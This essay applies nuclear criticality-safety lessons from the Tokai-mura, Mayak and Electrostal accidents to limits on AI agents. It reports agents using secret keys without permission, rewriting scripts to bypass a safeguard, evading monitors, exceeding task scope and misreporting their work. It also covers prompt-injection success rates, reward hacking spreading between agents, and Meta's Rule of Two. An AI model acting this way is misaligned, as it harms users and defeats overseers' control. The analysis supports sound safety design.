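According to McLaughlin and colleagues, three workers were preparing a solution containing about 16.8 kg of uranium to make fuel for an experimental reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8%, while the company's two main production buildings handled nothing above 5%. The higher enrichment limited each batch to 2.4 kg, so the job took seven batches. Under the licence, workers were supposed to dissolve the uranium in a dedicated vessel and store the solution in tall, narrow columns, where even the full amount would have been far from critical.

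The company had already departed from the licence by telling workers to dissolve the uranium in open steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers then made a much more dangerous change by using a nearby precipitation vessel, 45 cm wide and holding about 100 litres, instead of the storage columns. The tap under the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made it hard to fill the product containers. The vessel was easier to drain and had a stirrer to keep the product uniform.

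On 29 September the workers poured four batches into the vessel by hand, through a funnel. The next morning they added two more and had almost finished pouring the seventh when the radiation alarms sounded. The vessel then held about 45 litres of solution and nearly seven times the uranium allowed in one batch.

Everyone evacuated, but radiation levels were also high at the first assembly point, so they had to move again. The plant had no criticality alarm system because its licence stated that a criticality accident was not a credible event. Specialists and neutron detectors had to come from other nearby nuclear sites. The chain reaction lasted nearly 20 hours. About four and a half hours after it began, the mayor advised people living within 350 metres to leave, and the prefecture later advised everyone within 10 km to stay indoors.

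Water in a cooling jacket around the vessel was helping to sustain the reaction. Shortly after midnight, teams of three began taking turns to disconnect the jacket's pipes from outside the building, working briefly to limit their radiation doses. Draining some of the water cut the power to about a quarter, but the reaction continued until they forced out the rest with argon gas. They then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to make sure the reaction couldn't restart.

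The man who held the funnel died after 82 days, and the man who poured the solution died after 210. The third worker, who was at a desk a few metres away, spent almost three months in hospital. About 90% of the roughly 200 evacuated residents received less than 5 millisieverts (0.5 rem), and none received more than 25 millisieverts.

McLaughlin and colleagues list several likely factors in the JCO accident, including pressure to work efficiently and a poor understanding of criticality at every level of the company. They also blame the shared belief that an accident was not credible, which led both JCO and the licensing officials to review the procedures, equipment and human factors inadequately. Adequate reviews might have corrected that belief.

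The accident needed only one change in conditions, which was the use of a wider vessel. The planned amount of solution was safe in the columns but not in that vessel. Some critics of the NRC also count one change but call it a loss of control over mass. Either way, the change was credible by the NRC's test of motive, because the wider vessel made an awkward job easier and nobody had to act irrationally to use it.

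Convenience also contributed to the fatal accident at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, in July 1964. Workers cleaned slightly contaminated solvent by the laborious method of shaking it in narrow bottles. When a backlog built up, a supervisor let an operator use a wide mixing vessel, provided the solvent contained very little uranium. Eight days later an operator mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for one of solvent and poured it into the vessel. He died 49 hours later. Analysts looking for credible departures could start with the steps that workers find slow or tiring, because workers have a reason to change them.

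### What agents are able to change

The changes possible for an AI agent depend first on its tools. An agent that can only read files may give its user bad advice, but one that can edit files or send money can do damage directly. The largest survey of such tools is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, March 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. The tools came from 19,388 servers, the small programs that make tools available to agents. An AI model classified each tool as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). To check the results, 14 people each classified 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

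Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. About 67% of all the tools were for software development and other computing work.

Downloads measure use imperfectly. Stein could match them to only 3,854 servers, and they count installations, not how often an agent calls a tool. They also miss many tools that run remotely, and may reflect what developers are trying out more than what companies rely on. The shift towards action is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

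A tool's breadth may matter more for judging credibility than whether it acts. An analyst can list most of what a tool for booking meeting rooms might do wrong, but can't do the same for a tool that can click on anything on a screen. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, were 14% of those published but 45% of downloads. People agreed with the model less often about this category (72% of the time).

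### How often agents act without authorisation

The study of tools shows what agents could do but not how often they overstep. Some of the best public figures on overstepping come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, the models did office work in realistic applications. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. Testers ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

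| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, no confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Sending data where it should not go, no policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Sending data where it should not go, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders, no policy | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders, with the policy | 8.4% | 1.4% |

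The confirmation policy is an administrative safeguard, meaning that it depends on a person or an AI model following a procedure. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by a factor of five but had much less effect on Astra's, which were fewer to begin with. It didn't reduce how often Astra sent data to the wrong place.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work because the tests were deliberately hard. For a more typical sample, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the final step in a simulation. A monitoring system flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times.

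In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret access key in a running service and used it without permission to read messages. In another, it rewrote a deployment script to get around a safeguard that was blocking the change the user had requested. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions. Tokai-mura is a fairly close parallel, since there too the unauthorised step made it easier to finish the job.

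Unauthorised action by a busy agent is not an unlikely change in the nuclear sense of the word. At a rate of 0.063%, or about one in 1,600 tasks, an office whose agents complete 100 tasks a day would see a serious flag about every 16 days. To expect no more than one in 20 years, the office would need a rate of one in 730,000, about 460 times lower.

Even a perfect test record would be weak evidence of such a low rate. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. To support a claim of one in 730,000, testers would need about 2.2 million trials without a failure. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, that result rules out only rates above roughly one in 18,000, and only if the monitor would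 have caught every case.

The simulation could be wrong in either direction. It covered OpenAI's own staff, who have unusual access. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed it was aware that it might be in a test. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so the monitor may have missed some cases.

Small changes in instructions can have large effects on these rates. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took harmful actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out using it, Astra did so in 2 of 500, about 30 times less often. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so it is unclear how it would have acted on the real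 internet.

Agents have also overstepped outside simulations, as in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved experimental OpenAI agents according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

A rate measured for one model may not hold for the next. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports that OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that the model also acted without users' permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so the September figures no longer describe its newest model. An operator who has judged a change unlikely for one version has to judge it again for the next.

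### When somebody causes the change on purpose

Deliberate attacks are harder to fit into the rule than mistakes and overeagerness, whose rates people can try to measure. In its plans for Astra's release, OpenAI distinguishes abuse by malicious users from unauthorised actions by the model. Prompt injection has elements of both, because an outsider intends the harm and the agent carries it out while working for someone who did not want it.

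A valve leaks at a rate that depends on its condition, whether or not a leak would be useful to someone, but an attacker who fails can try again with a different approach. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the injected instructions in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

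The security company Gray Swan measured the effect of repetition more directly, using 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Astra's rate is a big improvement, but it is still far too high to treat a successful attack as unlikely if the agent reads material from many strangers. An attacker can also wait until another safeguard isn't working, or try to disable it first, which undermines the assumption that the two changes are independent.

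The incentive to attack an agent grows with its affordances, so attacks may be rare when there is little to gain. Hardly anyone would put much effort into exposing a surprise party, but an agent's access to a bank account gives people a reason to attack it. In a nuclear plant, by contrast, adding uranium to a vessel doesn't make its valves more likely to leak. An operator who judges attacks unlikely therefore has to repeat the judgment whenever the agent gains access to something valuable.

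The NRC's draft guidance considers mistakes, equipment failures and external events, but not sabotage. Of its three grounds for dismissing an event as not credible, only physical impossibility still works against an attacker. Historical frequencies don't predict what a determined person will do next. The guidance also dismisses long chains of human errors that nobody has a motive to make, but an attacker would have a motive.

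### Treating prompt injection as normal

Designers could treat prompt injection as a normal condition instead of a contingency. This fits the NRC's definitions well, since a normal condition can occur while every safeguard is working, and an event that happens regularly can't be a contingency. An agent that reads web pages or mail from strangers can encounter hostile text on any day, even when nothing has broken. Its designers would therefore assume that hostile text will arrive, and would still require two unlikely changes after that before the forbidden outcome could occur.

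Whether an arrangement satisfies the rule can depend on how likely the agent is to obey a planted instruction. Suppose an office assistant has access to the planning notes for a surprise party, and the guest of honour hides a request for them in an email to the assistant. The mail server holds back anything addressed to the guest. If the assistant is unlikely to obey, a leak requires two unlikely changes, because the assistant must obey and the server must fail. But if the guest can send hundreds of emails, the assistant is no longer unlikely to obey at least one. A leak then requires only one unlikely change, the server's failure, so the arrangement no longer satisfies the rule. The organiser could fix this by giving incoming mail to a different assistant that has no access to the notes, provided that this separation and the server are unlikely to fail together.

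The judgment may differ for an agent with little exposure, such as one that reads only documents written by a few trusted colleagues. Hostile text can reach it only if someone tampers with a document or a colleague turns against the office. The operator could reasonably count that as an unlikely change if there is evidence that such tampering is rare.

Treating obedience as normal simplifies the analysis because designers no longer have to estimate how the model will behave. They assume that it may do anything its affordances allow, then work out what it could reach, as in Spera's closure calculation. They still apply double contingency, but they count only failures of safeguards outside the model and don't rely on its good behaviour.

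A drawback of the double contingency rule is that many useful agents would fail it. A customer service agent has to read messages from strangers and look up private records, and it is hard to put two independent barriers between those activities without making the agent much slower. Nuclear practice makes an exception for shielded operations, and an operator might make a similar one for an agent that could at worst issue a small refund, but not for one that could empty an account.

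The safeguards still counted must also withstand deliberate attack. A software filter that rarely fails in ordinary use may fail quickly once someone looks for a flaw, especially with help from a model as good at finding them as Astra. Withholding an affordance altogether is safer, because no injected instruction can make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. But fewer things are truly impossible in software than in physics, as the agents' improvised message board in the July incident showed.

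## Checking that safeguards fail independently and that the first failure is noticed

The terms "independent" and "concurrent" in the double contingency rule are easy to misapply. Safeguards that share a weakness look the same on paper as independent ones, and a broken safeguard often causes no trouble until someone needs it.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a valve and an alarm each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times:

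0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. That cause alone disables both once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.01). The devices' other failures can also coincide (0.009 × 0.009), so the total is about 0.00108, or once in 925 times. The pair fails about 11 times as often as before, although each device is just as reliable.

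Adding a third device with the same weakness would barely help. Three devices would fail together once in a million times if their failures were independent, but the power cut would still make them fail together about once in 1,000 times.

Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. The NRC explains in a handbook on assessing risks at power reactors that the simple beta factor model assumes a shared cause always disables the whole group. The NRC's reactor models use a more detailed version, which separately estimates how often a failure affects exactly one device, two devices and so on. The beta factor remains useful where data are scarce.

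The handbook lists four things that can make devices fail together: how they are used, their surroundings, their design or manufacture, and their maintenance. Buying from two manufacturers doesn't guarantee two designs, and even different designs can have a part in common. At the Sequoyah nuclear power station in 1998, the packing failed on both electric and turbine-driven pumps, so having different drives gave no protection against a problem with the seals.

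For process plants, the NRC treats two changes as dependent if any credible event could cause both. It generally doesn't accept related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, as independent. Even two separately drawn samples usually can't serve as both contingencies, because it is hard to rule out something that affects both samples.

### One wrong figure at Mayak

At the Mayak plant on 16 December 1965, several checks failed because they all relied on one telephone call. As McLaughlin and colleagues describe, staff were recovering uranium from residues that usually contained less than 1% uranium. Under the rules, richer residues had to go to other areas with special requirements. On 15 December a shift supervisor broke these rules by telling an operator to roast a richer batch, number 1726, in furnaces meant only for poor residues. Staff took a sample, but before the result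 came back they moved the batch in with others waiting to be dissolved.

The laboratory found that batch 1726 was 44% uranium and wrote this in its sample book, but didn't tell the recovery area. An operator noticed that the figure was missing and telephoned for it. The laboratory gave him the result for batch 1826, which was 0.32%, about 138 times too low. He copied it onto the record card for batch 1726 and onto the container's label.

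The next day 5 kg of the batch went into a vessel with a limit of 0.3 kg of uranium. According to the label, those 5 kg contained 16 g of uranium, but they actually contained about 2.2 kg, more than seven times the limit. The alarm sounded about ten minutes after the operator turned off the heating and mixing. The reaction flared up 11 times before an engineer dropped a ball of cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons, into the vessel. Nobody received more than 0.3 rem.

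The plant had many safeguards, including separate areas for rich residues, a laboratory analysis, a record card, a label and a mass limit. But once the batch was in the wrong area, all the others depended on one figure. Comparing the card with the label would not have exposed the mistake, because both had the same wrong figure. Only the laboratory's book or a new measurement could have exposed it. The NRC's examples of inadequate safeguards include a very similar one, which depends on a single sample being correctly drawn, labelled, analysed, recorded and read.

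Like every process accident, this one had several causes. It arguably took two independent changes, since the batch went to the wrong area and the laboratory read out the wrong result, but neither change looks unlikely. A supervisor ordered the batch sent there, and a telephone mix-up similar to the laboratory's had contributed to an accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine less than three years earlier.

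Something similar could happen to the office assistant and the mail server that are meant to keep the surprise party secret. Suppose both look up the guest of honour's address in the same staff directory, but the directory doesn't list the guest's second address. Both safeguards then fail because of the same missing entry: the assistant doesn't recognise the second address on a mailing list, and the server doesn't stop the message.

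AI agents can also repeat the mistake at Mayak through stored memory. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" when an agent saves something from a passing exchange and later treats it as established knowledge. If the agent then checks its work against its own notes, the check will confirm any error in them.

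### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Because the first fault only has to last until the second occurs, the time it takes to find and fix a fault matters as much as how often it happens. The NRC's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology* gives a formula for two independent devices that both have to work continuously. If a valve fails first and an alarm fails while the valve is still broken, the yearly rate is

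valve failures per year × years each valve failure lasts × alarm failures per year.

Suppose each device fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average:

| How long the broken valve goes unrepaired | Calculation | Alarm also fails |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.1 × 1/365 × 0.1 = 0.000027 a year | Once in 36,500 years |
| Six months | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year | Once in 200 years |

Leaving the fault for six months rather than a day makes the double failure about 180 times as frequent. The alarm could also fail before the valve, which analysts count as a separate sequence. If staff take equally long to notice a broken alarm, including this sequence doubles the rate in both cases.

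As a rough guide, the NRC's method classes an accident sequence as highly unlikely if it happens less than about once in 100,000 years. To reach that figure in the example, staff would have to find and repair the failed valve in less than nine hours. If they never found it, they would be relying on the alarm alone, which would fail about ten years later on average.

NRC staff therefore judge some designs by whether anyone would notice a fault. They accept a pipe inside another pipe if a probe between the two would quickly detect a leak from the inner one. They reject a double-walled vessel if vessels of that type have leaked before and nobody can detect a leak between the walls, because the inner wall could have failed years ago without anyone noticing.

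At the Electrostal plant near Moscow, staff had a quick way to find such a fault but didn't use it. The plant converted uranium hexafluoride into oxide powder and moved the powder by suction. Two cloth filters kept the powder out of the vacuum system, which contained water and a vessel 65 cm wide. On each of the four daily shifts, staff had to inspect the secondary filter and send a water sample for uranium testing. Results usually came back in about an hour and a half.

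In October 1965 the plant stopped for three days to clean the system and switch from 2% to 6.5% enriched uranium. According to the records, staff replaced the cloth in both filters. They also planned to add a third filter because of the higher enrichment, but the plant restarted on 22 October before they had installed it. On 3 November the criticality alarm sounded. Investigators found the primary filter missing and the secondary filter loose. About 70 kg of uranium had collected in the vacuum system, including 56 kg in the wide vessel. Nobody had taken a water sample in the roughly 48 shifts since the restart. No one was seriously hurt.

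The inspection procedure was also weak, because it required staff to check the primary filter only if the secondary one was too clogged to see through. Powder can slip around the edge of a loose filter, so the secondary filter may have stayed fairly clear, leaving staff no reason to check the primary one. In that case, one fault helped to hide the other. The water samples would have revealed both, because they measured what had got past the filters. The investigators couldn't establish when either filter had gone wrong, so both faults may have dated from the October cleaning and had a common cause.

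AI systems can also fail without anyone noticing. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most consequential failures in deployed systems are often plausible enough to pass for normal work, and that some weaken people's ability to catch later errors. For example, users can stop checking after a long run of good answers. Their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't measure how common such failures are, but plants have a similar problem, since a silent alarm may mean that all is well or that the alarm is broken.

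The formula above needs adjusting for an agent that makes mistakes often. Suppose the mail server's hold breaks once in ten years, and the assistant wrongly writes to the guest of honour about once every ten days. If someone repairs the hold within a day, the chance of a leak before then is about 10%, which works out to about one leak a century. If nobody notices for six months, a leak is almost certain. Sending the server a harmless test message every morning would keep most faults to a day or less. Even then, the arrangement wouldn't satisfy double contingency, because a mistake this frequent is too likely to count as a contingency.

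### Alignment techniques that would fail together

Developers also try to make the model itself safer, usually by combining several alignment techniques (methods of getting a model to behave as people intend). In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine how far these techniques share weaknesses. They point out that if ten safeguards each fail one time in ten but always fail together, using all ten is no better than using one.

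They consider seven techniques. Three fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- Human feedback rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- AI feedback uses another model's judgments instead, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

The other four are more varied. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, which are then trained on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain things and answer questions but not pursue goals of its own.

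Dung and Mai then ask which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or lost performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | All except representation engineering and iterated amplification |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | All except debate and Scientist AI |
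| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, iterated amplification, possibly Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

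The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share five of the seven weaknesses, largely because they rely on the same training process. Even if a developer uses all three, one of those shared weaknesses could defeat them all. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

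The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory and uncertain. They list conditions under which a technique might fail but don't estimate how likely those conditions are, so the table can't supply a beta factor. The table also leaves out safeguards outside the model, such as withholding a tool. Operators control these most directly, and several of the listed conditions would not affect them.

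### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's failure can also cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Most ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

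Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents whose record showed only honest work.

If two agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, both would cheat in about 0.5% of cases. If the second agent instead cheats 94% of the time after seeing the first one's cheat accepted, both would cheat in about 6.6% of cases (0.07 × 0.94), or 13 times as often. This fails the NRC's test of independence, since the first failure makes the second much more probable. Testing the agents one at a time would miss this effect, as it would with vessels in a plant.

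A shared instruction also acted as a common cause. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be marked as accepted. Among single agents who saw the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code was still there for other agents to read, and Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would help.

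Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. For these agents, noticing the first failure late made later ones harder to prevent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

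The effect did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how the models rank may depend on the task. The exact rates probably won't hold for other kinds of work, because every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and the record showed agents both how to cheat and that cheating was tolerated.

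### Can two copies of a model count as two safeguards?

Operators often have one model check another's work. The pair offers double protection only if the checker usually catches the worker's mistakes, but there is a lot of evidence that models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. If two models that were both wrong had chosen at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. They actually agreed much more often, and one closely related pair agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored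 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Using different developers' models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

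The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Errors by models from three leading developers had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

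Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects correlation with joint failure. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, the chance that both accept it is

p² + correlation × p × (1 − p).

For the valve and alarm, a beta factor of a tenth corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each failed once in 100 times with a correlation of 0.26, they would fail together about once in 370 times, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The tested models were wrong much more often than once in 100 times, so the correlation may differ for rare failures.

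The same study also provides part of the strongest argument for counting two similar models as two safeguards. With one method, switching to a different model family reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. An accurate checker from the same family may therefore catch more mistakes than a weaker one from a different family, so an operator who insists on diversity could be less safe.

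Vaid's reviewer provides more direct support. It ran on the same model as the agents whose work it reviewed, but it approved only one of 172 cheats. Vaid measured how often the reviewer failed when there was a cheat to catch, so this result requires no assumption of independence. Allowing for chance, the reviewer's true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. If agents cheat 7% of the time, about one in 2,500 submissions would be an approved cheat at the measured rate, and about one in 500 at the 3% rate.

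Separate sessions may also remove part of the common cause. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. The model was the same, so most of the difference came from what the agent had read.

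There is also a precedent in human practice. The NRC accepts checks by two people for the glovebox with a large margin, and the two can count as independent even though they may well share the same training and misconceptions.

This is a good reason to use a second copy of a model as a checker, but a weaker reason to count it as a second contingency. All 172 cheats were of one kind, so the low error rate doesn't rule out a different mistake that both copies would make every time. They might misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, or both follow an instruction planted in a document they read. Two sessions of one model are also more like one person checking twice than like two colleagues, and the NRC generally doesn't accept related actions by the same person as separate contingencies.

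A cautious operator could count a failure of both the worker and its checker as one contingency, and use the checker's measured record as evidence that it is unlikely. The other contingency would have to be the failure of something that doesn't rely on a model's judgment. In the party example, the mail server would qualify if it had its own complete list of the guest's addresses and someone tested it regularly.

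## Setting limits on tools, memory and autonomy

The mail server's hold on messages to the guest of honour is an engineered safeguard, which is built into equipment or software and works whether or not anyone follows an instruction. Telling the assistant never to write to the guest is an administrative safeguard, because it works only if the assistant complies. People who set limits for agents have to choose one kind or combine both, and nuclear plant operators have decades of experience with the drawbacks of each.

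### Why plants prefer engineered safeguards

US regulations require the designers of new nuclear facilities to prefer engineered controls to administrative ones where practicable, mainly because engineered controls are more reliable. A narrow enough vessel stays subcritical even if an operator adds too much material or misreads a label, whereas a mass limit works only if somebody weighs, records and adds up the material correctly every time. At Mayak in 1965, such a limit failed because of one wrong figure given over the telephone.

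An engineered safeguard protects only the work that goes through it. The narrow columns at Tokai-mura would have held all seven batches safely, but nothing physical stopped the workers from using a wider vessel. A narrow vessel keeps its shape without power or maintenance, but some engineered safeguards, such as a detector that closes a valve, have moving parts that need both.

Narrow vessels reduce output. A cylinder a third as wide as another holds a ninth as much per metre of height, so a plant would need nine of them to replace one wide tank of the same height, with space between them to limit interaction. Administrative safeguards take little effort to introduce, but they take up staff time with every batch. JCO's mass limit turned one job into seven batches, and Electrostal's procedure required a filter inspection and a water sample on every shift. Workers in a hurry can save that time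 by skipping the procedure, but they can't widen a vessel during a shift.

Withholding a tool from an AI agent is the closest equivalent to using a narrow vessel. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's misuse of the internet but did not end it. Disconnecting the internet would have prevented it. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent five tools, including one that could run any command on its computer. In a scenario that needed only the tools for reading and writing files, the agent still used the command tool in four of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably (anything from 12% to 74% is plausible), but the agent could not have done this without the command tool.

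### Meta's Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta published a rule for people who decide which affordances an agent may have at the same time. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input, such as mail from strangers.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

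A session lasts as long as the model keeps the same context window, which is the text it can draw on while it works. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session partway through, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions or another reliable method to check them. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

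Meta drew on two earlier ideas. One is a rule of two from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, against code that combines untrustworthy input, a programming language prone to memory errors and high privileges. The other is from the software developer Simon Willison. His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent, because whoever wrote the content could use the agent to steal the data. Meta's second and third properties are broader than Willison's. They include sensitive systems and changes of any kind, so Meta's rule also covers a planted instruction to delete files or spend money.

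Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could instruct it to collect private mail and send it to a stranger. Removing any one property breaks the chain:

| Properties left | What the designer changes | What happens to the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Email-Bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. | It never reaches the model. |
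| A and C | Email-Bot works in a test environment with no sensitive data or systems. | The model may obey, but has nothing valuable to send. |
| A and B | Email-Bot writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. | The model may obey, but the message doesn't get to the attacker. |

Meta describes three more agents, one for each pair. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details (A and B), so a person has to confirm every reservation or payment. The assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself, because an address can carry data out.

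A research assistant fills in forms on any website and reads the results (A and C). Its browser has no saved logins and runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. The assistant gets little private information beyond the user's request, and the user learns how it may share that information.

The third agent writes and runs code on a company's internal systems (B and C). Its designers want it to work fast with few human interruptions, so they filter what it reads according to who wrote it. When the filter blocks something harmless, a person can review it and let it through.

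An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with A and C to browse the internet, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text from the first stage is still in the context window, so if the agent could communicate again, it would have all three properties.

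### Objections to the rule

Meta published the rule with a diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), that marked every pair of properties "Safe" and all three together "Danger". Willison reviewed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), two days after it appeared, and soon added an objection. As he explained on a forum under the name simonw, an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He saw no neat fix, because an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

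Meta's definitions partly answer this objection. Property B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent with only A and C should be unable to change anything important. This works where people agree on what is sensitive. It is less convincing for an agent that posts to a public forum in its user's name. The forum holds no private data and may not look like a sensitive system, but an attacker could still get the agent to post an insult that loses the user a friend or a job.

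The pair without untrusted input has a different weakness, which is the agent's own mistakes. If the filter works, nobody can plant instructions for Meta's internal coding agent, but the agent can still damage a production system. OpenAI's tests of Astra recorded unauthorised transactions and the use of a secret key with no attacker involved. Meta acknowledges that the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and is insufficient against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or the spread of spam.

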